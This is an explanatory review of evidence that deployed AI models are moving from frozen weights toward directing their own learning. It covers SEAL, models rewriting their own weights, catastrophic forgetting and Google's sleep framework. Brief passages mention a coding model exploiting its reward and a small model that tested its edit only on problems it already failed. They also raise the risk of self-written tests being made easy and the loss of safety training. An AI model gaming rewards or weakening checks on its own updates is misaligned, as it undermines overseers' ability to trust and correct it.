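# Indicators that deployed AI systems are moving from fixed weights to self-directed learning

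## What separates a fixed-weight model from one that directs its own learning?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network that predicts what text should follow an input. It computes each prediction using numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Further rounds of training adjust the weights in much the same way to make useful answers more likely. The developer then saves the weights as a checkpoint, tests it, and puts it into service, which is called deployment.

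Most deployed models are frozen, meaning their weights do not change while people use them. Researchers and a few companies are working on models that keep learning after release, and in some research systems the model partly determines what it learns. It is hard to judge whether such models are replacing frozen ones without a fairly exact definition of "learning", because people use the word for several different things a deployed system can do.

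The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In the fixed-weight version, developers train CodeBot on code repositories up to a cutoff date, freeze the weights, evaluate it and release it. Users work with the same model for months before the developers collect feedback and train, test and release CodeBot v2. In the meantime, a CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it can keep making a mistake that its user has corrected a hundred times. In the alternative version, the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or fixes a suggestion, so there is no v2, and by month six CodeBot is no longer the same model that the evaluators tested.

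Developers have two reasons to freeze a model's weights. Test results describe the product only while the shipped weights match the tested ones. Training a network on something new can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, because old and new learning share the same weights. CodeBot's training to refuse requests for malware is stored in those weights too, so it could also be lost. Freezing the weights means that all the learning has to happen elsewhere. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts do the learning for them by rebuilding the model with new data.

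### Four levels of learning after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts deployed systems by what changes when they adapt. At the lowest level, a frozen system carries nothing over from one question to the next. The next level is in-context learning, which lasts only for the session. If a user tells CodeBot that the team indents with tabs, it does so until the session closes. A system with storage-based learning writes notes, files or records to an external memory and reads them back in later sessions, as chatbots with a memory feature do. In parameter-based learning, experience changes the system's own parameters, so the effect lasts without any notes. One system can combine several of these types, and both storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all users.

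In this scheme, "frozen" describes a whole system. A model that is frozen in the usual sense, with unchanging weights, can be part of a system that learns from its context or its notes, as many commercial models are. "Parameters" is broader than "weights". Pacchiardi and colleagues include the way an agent's parts connect, so an agent that rewrites its own surrounding software reaches their top level even if none of its weights change. Post-deployment weight updating is a narrower term for changing the weights of a model in service in response to its use. Continual learning is the umbrella term for improving from a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities, by any mechanism.

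The scheme has a compact notation. Call the system's internal state after turn t of session s *z(s, t)*. The state can hold earlier inputs and outputs, stored notes, weights and anything else that bears on the next answer. Given a new input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution

p(output | *z(s, t)*, *x*).

The state can change after each turn, depending on the input, the output and any feedback from the surroundings. In a frozen system it never changes, so *z(s, t)* = *z(0, 0)* for every session and turn, and the output depends only on the input *x*. With in-context learning, the state changes during a session and then resets. With storage, the notes survive the reset, and with parameter-based learning, the weights can also change.

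Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that a user starts on purpose, and ordinary new versions from the provider. Both change a model's weights after release, but neither involves the "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience" that interests them. The exclusion seems right, since otherwise every product update would count as learning during deployment. But their four levels measure what changes and how long the change lasts, not how autonomous the adaptation is. Pacchiardi and colleagues do mention that systems can vary in self-directedness, and they ask that test environments allow for this.

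### Who makes the decisions

A second formula helps to show what is missing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on sequences of professional assignments, describes each learning step as

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience),

where U is the update rule. If the model is frozen, U hands back the old weights and changes only the notes. The formula is silent on where the experience comes from, who supplied U, and whether anyone checks the new weights before they replace the old ones. It also has no term for what the learning is for.

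Those gaps give four decisions: what to learn from, how to change the weights, whether to keep the change, and what goal the change serves. A person, a fixed procedure or the model can make each one. The resulting grid is a working tool for interpreting the evidence. It isn't taken from a published scheme, but similar breakdowns exist. For instance, Dupoux and colleagues list the jobs that an autonomous learner would have to take over from people: finding and curating data, building and adjusting the training recipe, and benchmarking the result. These jobs match the first three decisions fairly well, but none matches the choice of goal.

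A decision counts as a person's if someone looks at the individual case and could say no. It counts as a fixed procedure's if a rule that engineers wrote beforehand settles it without them. It counts as the model's if the model's own output settles it and the training system acts on that output. People also write the fixed procedures, but in a loop that runs every few hours they may never see the individual case.

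The middle category is needed because low human involvement can mean either that a model directs its own learning or that it follows a fixed automatic process. *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making* (2026) takes roughly the simpler approach of grading only human involvement, separately for the training signal and for the weight update. Its lowest grade for the signal goes to cases such as the initial training of a language model on unlabelled text, on the ground that the model extracts the signal autonomously. But the model chooses nothing in that training, since people gathered the text and the rule (predict the next piece of it) never varies. A forecaster who looks only at human involvement will therefore count quite old technology as self-directed.

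A model that directs its own learning chooses **what to learn from**. An engineer might pick CodeBot's training examples by hand, or a rule might collect every suggestion that users accepted or rejected. CodeBot makes the choice itself only if, for example, it detects that it keeps failing with one library and requests practice on it. Influencing the data is not enough, because any deployed model does that. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw a similar line between surroundings that react to a system's output and a system that actively picks its next input.

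Deciding how to change a model's weights means choosing the form of the training examples, the size of each adjustment, and which weights may change. An engineer can make these choices for each run, a script can apply the same settings every time, or the model can write its own examples and choose the settings.

**Whether to keep the change.** Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) show in *Selection Is Not Learning* that a system which picks good lessons still needs a separate check on the outcome. They examined loops in which a model trains on AI-generated tasks, where the usual practice is to admit tasks that look learnable and keep every resulting update. Of 96 updates on tasks with verified answers, 60 failed to make the correct answers more likely. They also prove that observing the model before an update cannot determine whether the update will help. Two situations can look identical beforehand,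 with equally valid tasks and the same step size, yet the update helps in one and does equal harm in the other. They propose freezing the updated model, comparing it with its predecessor on fresh questions, and keeping it only if it does better. Across three such loops, this cut the share of accepted updates that were harmful from 47–77% to 13–16%. On the grid, this check is a fixed procedure, which improved the loops without giving the model more control over its learning.

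**What goal the change serves.** So far, a person nearly always sets the goal, such as having CodeBot write code that users keep. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of self-improving systems since the 1980s, finds that outsiders still control the goals, the checks and the right to evaluate in all of them. Experiments in which models do choose goals suggest that their choices need careful interpretation. In the potion-making task of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose freely from potions the researchers had listed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured easy two-ingredient potions over four-ingredient ones more than people did. Most models in the study also tended to repeat their previous choice and to favour the first potion listed, although the order has no bearing on what is worth learning.

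*Continual Learning Exam* contains the closest published parallel to the grid, a scale of five tiers. At the first tier, predefined rules determine what an agent learns from, when it updates and what it keeps. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself, for goals that others supply. At the third, it does this in unfamiliar fields. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a given research problem, and at the fifth, it sets its own research goals. The paper places products such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the first tier, with signs of the second. The scale is good for ranking agents, but it groups the decisions together and doesn't distinguish saved notes from changed weights. It also has no tier for a system that writes its own training data but doesn't decide whether the result is kept, and some of the most discussed research involves systems of this kind.

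### Five cases on the grid

| Case | What changes | What to learn from | How to change the weights | Whether to keep the change | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that remembers a name | Notes only | Model, for its notes | Does not arise | Does not arise | Person |
| A quarterly retrain | Weights, in a new version | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| A product retrained every few hours on user reactions | Weights of the model in service | Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure | Person |
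| A model that edits its own weights on a set task | Weights of a research model | Model, from supplied material | Model, in part | Fixed procedure | Person |
| An AI that designs its successor's training | Weights of a different model | Model, in part | Model, in part | Person | Person |

The chatbot's weights do not change, though it can feel like the most personal learner of the five. When it greets a returning user by name, it has looked the name up in its saved notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something bad the model has learned from its weights. Some forecasters think that good notes and long contexts will make weight updates unnecessary, in which case such systems would stay in this row however capable they became.

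When a model is retrained every quarter, engineers still direct its learning, even though every weight changes. They choose the data and the training recipe, read the test results and decide whether to release the model.

The clearest example of the third case is Composer, a coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model can ship with new weights as often as every five hours. Before each release, a pipeline turns users' reactions into rewards, and test suites check for regressions. Engineers define the reward and repair it when the model finds a way to exploit it. The weights change in response to use, which distinguishes this case from a quarterly retrain, but the model does not choose what to learn or which updates to make.

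In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples from a passage and, in a separate puzzle-solving experiment, choose settings such as the learning rate. The researchers fixed the task, the test and the reward. The changes went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can add to a frozen model, train separately and remove. The model made real decisions about its own weights, but in a laboratory exercise with no users.

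The successor case fits the grid least well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, concerns AI systems that speed up the development of later ones. According to The Decoder, the company envisions a path from purely human programming to systems that could eventually train themselves. Some of these decisions are already shifting to AI. In an internal experiment reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. However good such choices become, the weights that change belong to another model and arrive as a new version, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude.

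### A working definition of the shift

A model directs its own learning when it selects what to learn, designs the update to its weights, or decides whether to keep that update. The shift from fixed weights is under way when general-purpose models in ordinary deployment repeatedly learn this way in response to their use. A single commercial product that did this would show that the shift had begun, but not that self-directed learning had become the normal way to run a model.

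Weight updating alone does not meet the definition. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) notes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, recommender systems refit themselves daily on users' clicks, yet they are not generally thought to direct their own learning. Composer's loop is a related but far more sophisticated process. Faster retraining removes one obstacle to self-directed learning, because the machinery for changing a live model has to exist before a model can steer it. But a company could run that machinery every five minutes while engineers and their scripts still made all the decisions. Zweiger and colleagues' system also fails to meet the definition, because it directs part of its learning but is not deployed.

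The definition does not require the model to choose its own goal. A model that picks its lessons, writes its updates and approves the results is already very different from a frozen one, even if its owner set the goal, and a definition that also required the model to choose the goal would miss most of the change. The greater risk is probably that the definition is too loose. A developer could ask a model to mark each of its conversations "useful for training" or "not useful", retrain it on the useful ones, and claim that the model selects what it learns. That would be literally true, but the model would only be choosing among conversations it already had, which should count for much less than searching for what it lacks.

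Recursive self-improvement is a separate and more demanding idea, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, stresses that repeated optimisation does not establish it, and finds that existing systems have improved how they produce later updates only in limited settings. A model could direct its own learning for years at a steady pace. Conversely, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next while every model that the public uses stays frozen. Growing automation inside the laboratories is therefore weak evidence about deployed models, unless new versions start to come so often, and with so little human review, that there is little practical difference between a release and an update.

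## Can models already choose and write changes to their own weights?

In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a study of what still kept AI from automating most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. They used this evidence to draw up eight indicators of progress. They found that the systems of September 2025 were not adaptable enough, among other weaknesses.

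Adaptability here means learning on the job, including what a role involves and what it is for. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the study, describes two ways it could improve. Models could take in more text at once or make better use of it, and developers could find fast ways to adapt a model's weights to a particular use. Some of the experts thought that automating most cognitive work would be impossible without continual learning, for which current models arguably have no natural mechanism. AISI names Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), the system by Zweiger and colleagues, and suggests that advances in such techniques "could serve as a leading indicator", especially if they move from laboratory demonstrations to real use.

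AISI sets no threshold for how much self-adaptation would count. Adaptability could also improve through longer contexts alone, with the weights still frozen. Because AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect further scaling of language models to be enough, the study may understate how many researchers think a new way of learning is needed. Still, the indicator is specific enough to track. In May 2026 Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight modification after deployment as under research, while in-context learning and memory features were in wide use. There has been more progress on the laboratory part of the indicator than on deployment.

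### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL as one loop inside another. In the main experiment, each item was a short passage with a set of questions and answers about it. A round of the outer loop used 50 passages and went like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. This text is the "self-edit".
2. A script trains an adapter on the passage and the self-edit, which yields a slightly changed model. This is the inner update.
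3. The changed model answers the questions without seeing the passage.
4. After trying five self-edits for the passage, the script keeps the one whose changed model scored best.
5. The script trains the original model to write more self-edits like the winners, and the next round begins.

If θ stands for the weights, the inner update is θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit), where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or ordinary training on example text. The outer loop is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It adjusts θ to raise the expected reward, which depends on how well the updated model answers the questions. Because θ′ depends on θ, a self-edit that helps the current model may not help a later one, so Zweiger and colleagues had to score new self-edits in every round. They tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, found both unstable, and settled on the simple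 filter in steps 4 and 5.

The researchers ran two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned the passages either one at a time or all together.

| What the model trained on | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
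| The passage and its own self-edits, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own self-edits, after reinforcement | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage had almost no effect. Having the model restate the content helped a good deal, even before it had practiced doing so. In the 200-passage test, restating accounted for most of the improvement, and practice added only 2.8 points. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's text in the one-passage test could easily be chance, but the 4.4-point lead in the 200-passage test is more convincing.

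In the second experiment, a Llama model with about a billion weights chose settings for its own training on grid puzzles, which it had to learn from a few examples. It picked from a menu which kinds of extra examples to generate, which parts of the text to train on, the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning, 29 of its 40 choices (72.5%) led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. These attempts covered eight puzzles that the researchers had picked because a good configuration could solve them. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

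SEAL also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one self-edit means training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. A round needed 750 of these trials and took about six hours on two H100 data-centre chips. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, another case of catastrophic forgetting. Every passage also needs questions and answers, because without them there is no reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they did not test this.

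In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that told the model what kind of text to produce, such as a list of implications. In a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write that instruction itself and choose the main training settings. When the model also saw a record of the best and worst instructions so far, it peaked at 45.1% on the passage questions. This beat SEAL's "implications" instruction but not the best human-written one, which asked for the passage to be rewritten in several ways and scored 50.3%. The model's ideas soon became very similar. The record made the search more robust for a while, but it could also speed up this loss of variety.

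Cheong and colleagues allowed only one round of self-improvement and kept the training method fixed, so their experiment is a narrow test of what a model would do with more control. It does suggest that letting a model make a decision doesn't necessarily improve the result. A forecaster who counted only the decisions handed to the model would have recorded progress here, even though the human-written instruction still performed better.

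### A model that edits its weights directly

SEAL changes the weights by ordinary training, in which a script computes the gradient, the direction in which to nudge each weight to reduce the model's error. Seventeen months after SEAL, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed this step in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics by writing new values into them. They credit a blog post by Takehi and colleagues with the nearest earlier result, in which a frontier model edited a separate, much smaller model that tended to get stuck in loops.

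A session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and receives its graded answers, with counts of how many were right and how many ran out of tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. It then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads and replaces its weights, answer practice problems with or without the current edit, or inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It can run the network up to 20 times and code up to 200 times. The copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit cannot disrupt the session.

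The researchers' software switches gradients off and blocks code that tries to compute them or run an optimiser, the program that normally applies them. It also blocks edits to the input and output layers, and edits that only multiply a whole matrix by a constant, which would work like changing how randomly the model samples. Any improvement must therefore come from values that the model's own code produced.

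The main tool for judging an edit is a paired test. The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that start off the sampling. For each problem *i*, let *dᵢ* be the share of answers the edited version gets right minus the share the unedited version gets right. Over *m* problems the estimated effect and its standard error are

δ = (*d₁* + … + *dₘ*) / *m*,  SE = √[ Σ(*dᵢ* − δ)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ].

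Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between problems. Some noise remains because the same seed does not reproduce an answer exactly, so one changed answer is no evidence that an edit worked.

Fan and colleagues first let the model decide for itself whether to submit an edit. In its first session, the model withdrew its edit. In its second, with a lower cap on answer length to reduce the compute needed for tests, it submitted a small change to one early layer. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems, each answered eight times, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The increase was only just statistically significant under the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

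The larger gains came from a second set of sessions, in which the software tested each finished edit on reserved practice problems and showed the model the result before it decided whether to submit the edit. Of the first eight such sessions, three produced no edit worth keeping, and in two more the model withdrew its edit after the test showed almost no effect. In the other three, the model submitted its edit, and accuracy on the 490 problems changed by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points (the largest gain was from 57.2% to 63.8%). The 0.5-point change could be noise, but the other two are much too large to be. Each of the sessions with the largest gains took only a few hours on a single chip.

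The best edit reduced how often the model ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, which was its main problem at the start. Before the edit, 33.6% of its answers to the 490 problems hit the 16,384-token limit. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. Its completed answers were usually right, with 96% correct in the diagnosis that used the lower token limit. The edit raised one number, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which carry a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less. Unfinished answers fell to 26.1%.

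That drop of 7.5 points is about the size of the gain in accuracy. The edit seems to have helped the model use mathematical ability it already had, and there is little sign that it learned any new mathematics. A higher token limit might have fixed some of the same answers, but it would have required more computation per answer, while the edit requires no extra computation once made. The 490 problems also came from the same pool as the practice set, so the result is evidence only about this kind of mathematics. A model that can diagnose and fix its own bad habits is useful, but learning on the job mostly requires acquiring knowledge or skills the model lacks, which is harder.

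Fan and colleagues' experiment is evidence that a model can sometimes improve itself once, with several attempts to choose from, but not that the improvements compound. Each of the eight sessions started from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the edit that gained 6.6 points did not build on the edit that gained 4.0. The plotted accuracy of "the model in use" only rises across the sessions, but the procedure didn't require a new edit to beat the old one. If those two sessions had happened in the opposite order, the line would have gone down. Three independent results would be in ascending order by chance one time in six. Fan and colleagues list running the next session on the edited model as future work.

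The researchers gave the same task to smaller Qwen3.5 models. The 2B model (2 billion weights) wrote code that failed nine times in ten, never ran itself, and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tested its edits 17 times, and the edited version solved nothing in any of those tests. It still kept adding edits until the end, when it withdrew them all. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

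Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The results fit this, but the evidence is thin because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The comparison is also uneven. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model withdrew its edit too, and none of the smaller models had a session with the less resource-intensive tests that helped the 27B model succeed. The clearest difference is that only the largest model changed what it did next in response to a failed test.

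A second experiment gives firmer support for the claim about scale, because all four model sizes worked under the same limits. When a model fails to fix an ordinary weakness, the result is hard to interpret, because direct edits may not be able to fix it. Fan and colleagues therefore planted a fault that they knew was fixable. They took a copy of the 27B model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with very strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

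After several wrong guesses, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others it checked. It capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix, but also in 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. Although the session had involved only text, the repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. None of the smaller models repaired its copy.

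This is impressive debugging, but the fault was easy to see for anyone who computed the right statistic. The 9B model's code even printed a figure that revealed the fault, and the model overlooked it. Calling this a model healing itself is a stretch, since a healthy model worked out how to repair a broken copy.

### Who decided what

Both systems give the model more control over the four decisions in the grid than any deployed product described so far, and self-rewriting gives it more than SEAL does.

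| Decision | SEAL | Self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| What to learn from | Model writes the examples, from supplied passages | Model picks which of its graded answers to study, from supplied problems |
| How to change the weights | Fixed training method; model chooses some settings in the puzzle experiment | Model, within limits |
| Whether to keep the change | Fixed procedure | Model, after a fixed check in the later sessions |
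| Goal | Person | Person |

In both cases, people set the task and supplied the right answers, which the systems needed to tell good edits from bad ones. Fan and colleagues also gave the model quite a lot of advice. They told it in the opening message to look at its failures first, find the components responsible, and compare itself with and without the edit. One of the ready-made functions weakened a chosen direction in a matrix, which is what the edit in the first set of sessions did. The best edit was of a different kind, a change to the time-step bias, so the model was not simply following the hint.

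The model's judgement may have added little to the decision to keep an edit, the step where self-rewriting looks most autonomous. In the second set of sessions, it submitted the three edits whose gains in the check were at least twice their standard error and withdrew the two whose gains were near zero. A one-line rule would have made the same choices. The check was also only a rough guide. Two edits that each gained 2.5 points on it gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on new problems.

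The 27B model directs part of its own learning under the working definition, because it designs the update and decides whether to submit it. Neither it nor SEAL was ever deployed, so neither is an example of the shift. Together, they are evidence that the technical components for self-directed learning exist, at least for tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Results that would count for more

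The most informative next result would be one showing that a model's edits to its weights build on each other. A researcher would start each session from the weights the last one produced, and test the model every time on both new problems and everything it could do before. As a control, the model would get the same number of sessions, each starting from the base weights, and keep only the best edit. This control is easy to run, and without it rising scores could just reflect more attempts. If the chain of edits clearly beat the best single edit, and kept doing so over dozens of sessions, that would be evidence that the gains compound.

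A model that found its own weaknesses would also be a considerable step. In both experiments, people decided what counted as failure and collected the problems that exposed it. A stronger system would do both itself during ordinary work. Choosing its own goals as well would take it further along the grid, but that would be of little value unless the goals were sensible. A model that writes its own tests can make them easy, so the result would need to be checked with a test the model did not write.

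A model with 27 billion weights is small by current standards. If the ability grows with size, a frontier model should be much better at changing its own weights, and should be able to repair more than a habit of running on. Outsiders can run these sessions only on open models because the method needs the weights, so only the developers can test the strongest closed models. If a frontier model failed, that would suggest the pattern across four Qwen models was specific to one model family and one task.

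AISI's condition was use outside the laboratory, and a product would be the strongest of the four signals. It would imply that a company had done enough work on safety and reliability to trust the edits and serve them to customers. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every self-made model before anyone uses it. Following this advice would return the third decision to a person, but the product would still meet the working definition if the model designed its own updates in response to use.

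## Can a model keep learning without losing what it knows?

A deployed model that kept changing its own weights would have to retain what it knows through hundreds or thousands of updates in a row. SEAL already forgot earlier passages when its researchers applied its edits one after another. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the human brain learns naturally from a changing stream of data, that artificial networks have great difficulty doing so, and that catastrophic forgetting is an important reason.

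### Why new training overwrites old

A model with only two weights, *w* and *v*, is enough to show the problem. Its answer to task A is *w*, which should be 6. Its answer to task B is *w* + *v*, which should be 2. Both tasks depend on *w*.

Training on task A alone leaves *w* = 6 and *v* = 0, so the model's answer to task B is 6, which is 4 too high. Training on task B then moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer. The two weights have the same effect, so each falls by 2, to *w* = 4 and *v* = −2. The model now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped from 6 to 4.

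Setting *w* = 6 and *v* = −4 would have solved both tasks perfectly. Training missed this solution because the error on task B contains no information about task A. The same thing happens in a language model, where each weight can contribute to many abilities and a batch of new examples covers very few of them.

Sometimes there really is no room for both tasks. Without *v*, the single weight *w* would have to be 6 and 2 at once. Engineers could add a penalty for moving away from the old value, so that training minimises

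(*w* − 2)² + λ(*w* − 6)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is *w* = (2 + 6λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, *w* goes to 2 and the model forgets task A. With λ = 1, it settles at 4, which is wrong by 2 on both tasks. With λ = 3, it settles at 5, which is closer to the old answer and further from the new one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, or keeping what the model has learned, and plasticity, its capacity to change.

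### Replay, penalties and adapters

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the two-weight model trains on both tasks together, it finds the perfect solution. But someone has to store the old examples and keep spending compute to train on them, and the examples have to cover everything worth keeping.

Engineers can also penalize changes to weights, most heavily for those that mattered most for earlier tasks. This works in the two-weight model too, because *v* can still change to fit the new task. Over a long sequence of tasks, though, more weights become important, leaving fewer free to change.

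An adapter is a stricter version of the same idea, equivalent to freezing *w* and training only *v*. As the title of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) indicates, the most common type of adapter forgets less but also learns less. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but could hardly turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

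An adapter protects the base model, but later updates to the adapter can still overwrite earlier ones. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They used 500 examples per task and no replay. The starting averages below are calculated from the gains they report.

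| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after all three tasks | Average change on the first two tasks after learning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points |

The method and settings were the same for all three models, so the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the model, and a good result on one model family is weak evidence about others. Paula and colleagues also found that training on arithmetic made every model worse at arithmetic, by 11 to 21 points. The training examples gave only the final number, which may have taught the models to skip the working. Whatever the cause, the models were not forgetting an earlier task, so a method that only protects old weights would not prevent this drop.

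### Parts that update at different speeds

Another approach lets different parts of the model change at different rates. Google researchers introduced an early version, Titans, in December 2024. It runs a small memory network alongside a main model whose weights stay frozen. When the memory network's prediction error on an input is large, it immediately takes a training step that changes its own weights. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. The tests mostly measured recall within one long text, so they are better evidence of a longer working memory than of learning that lasts for months.

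*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), from the same group, generalises the idea by treating a model as a set of nested optimisation problems. It aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism adapts to every new word but keeps nothing afterwards, and the layers that store knowledge never change after training. Hope, the model built on Nested Learning, adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these extremes. Each block keeps its weights fixed for a set number of steps while adding up the changes that training would have made, then applies them together. For example, one block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The faster blocks take in new material while the slower ones preserve older knowledge.

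According to the publication Transformer, the Hope models had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz himself doubted it would be enough.

### Google's sleep framework

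Hope still has a fixed amount of space, so repeated transfers from fast blocks to slow ones eventually overwrite something. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this with periods in which the model takes in no new data.

Sleep begins just before a fast block is due to change. The system computes the block's new weights without applying them. It adds a small group of extra weights to the next slower block and trains only those, until the model with the pending change behaves like the model before sleep. These extra weights now hold what the fast block was about to lose. The system then applies the pending change and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block. Engineers can build in the spare weights from the start and switch them on as needed, so the model has more space, but still a finite amount.

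A second phase, "dreaming", runs SEAL's loop on recent material, with two additions. The system switches on a randomly chosen part of the network while the model writes its training examples, which adds variety. It then tries out only the most promising examples and a few random ones. As with SEAL, someone still has to supply the test that decides the rewards, although Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as free of human supervision.

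| Test | SEAL | Sleep | Sleep without dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on passages learned one at a time | 46.7% | 48.9% | 35.7% |
| Questions on 200 passages learned together | 43.2% | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Grid puzzles | 72.5% | 80% | not reported |

The starting score on the passage questions was 31.9%, so most of the improvement comes from dreaming, the part inherited from SEAL. The lead over SEAL is small. On the puzzles, the sleep method got 32 of 40 attempts right, and SEAL got 29. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the sleep method raised the scores of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model by 0.9 to 5.4 points, and the added weights accounted for only about one point on each set.

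In a more direct test of forgetting, models learned to translate two languages new to them, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its gains once it had to handle both. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation came close to the scores it had reached on each language separately. This is encouraging, but a sequence of two languages is very short compared with a year of use. The largest models in the study had 8 billion weights, and Behrouz and colleagues did not report whether safety training survived.

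A forecaster could easily count this one result as three signals, because an early version was public in September 2025, the current paper dates from June 2026, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced it to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

The vocabulary can also mislead, because similar terms describe different designs. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), "dreaming" means organising an agent's saved memories without changing its weights. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a different design, which makes extra passes over recent text and stores the result in fast-changing weights before clearing the text. The paper's earlier tests used only synthetic data.

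### When a model learns from its users

All these experiments gave the model correct answers or a reliable score. A deployed model may have neither, so something has to decide which of its attempts it should learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied how much this choice matters, using small Qwen3 models that trained an adapter every night on their own work.

Most of the experiments used a model with 0.6 billion weights in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 new shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each result. A judge decided which attempts would become training examples. Overnight, a script trained the adapter on them, replaying the 150 most recent examples. An exam on 50 separate requests, scored from 0 to 100, measured progress. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some for a year.

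The first experiment compared four judges with a model that never learned. Scores started at about 13.

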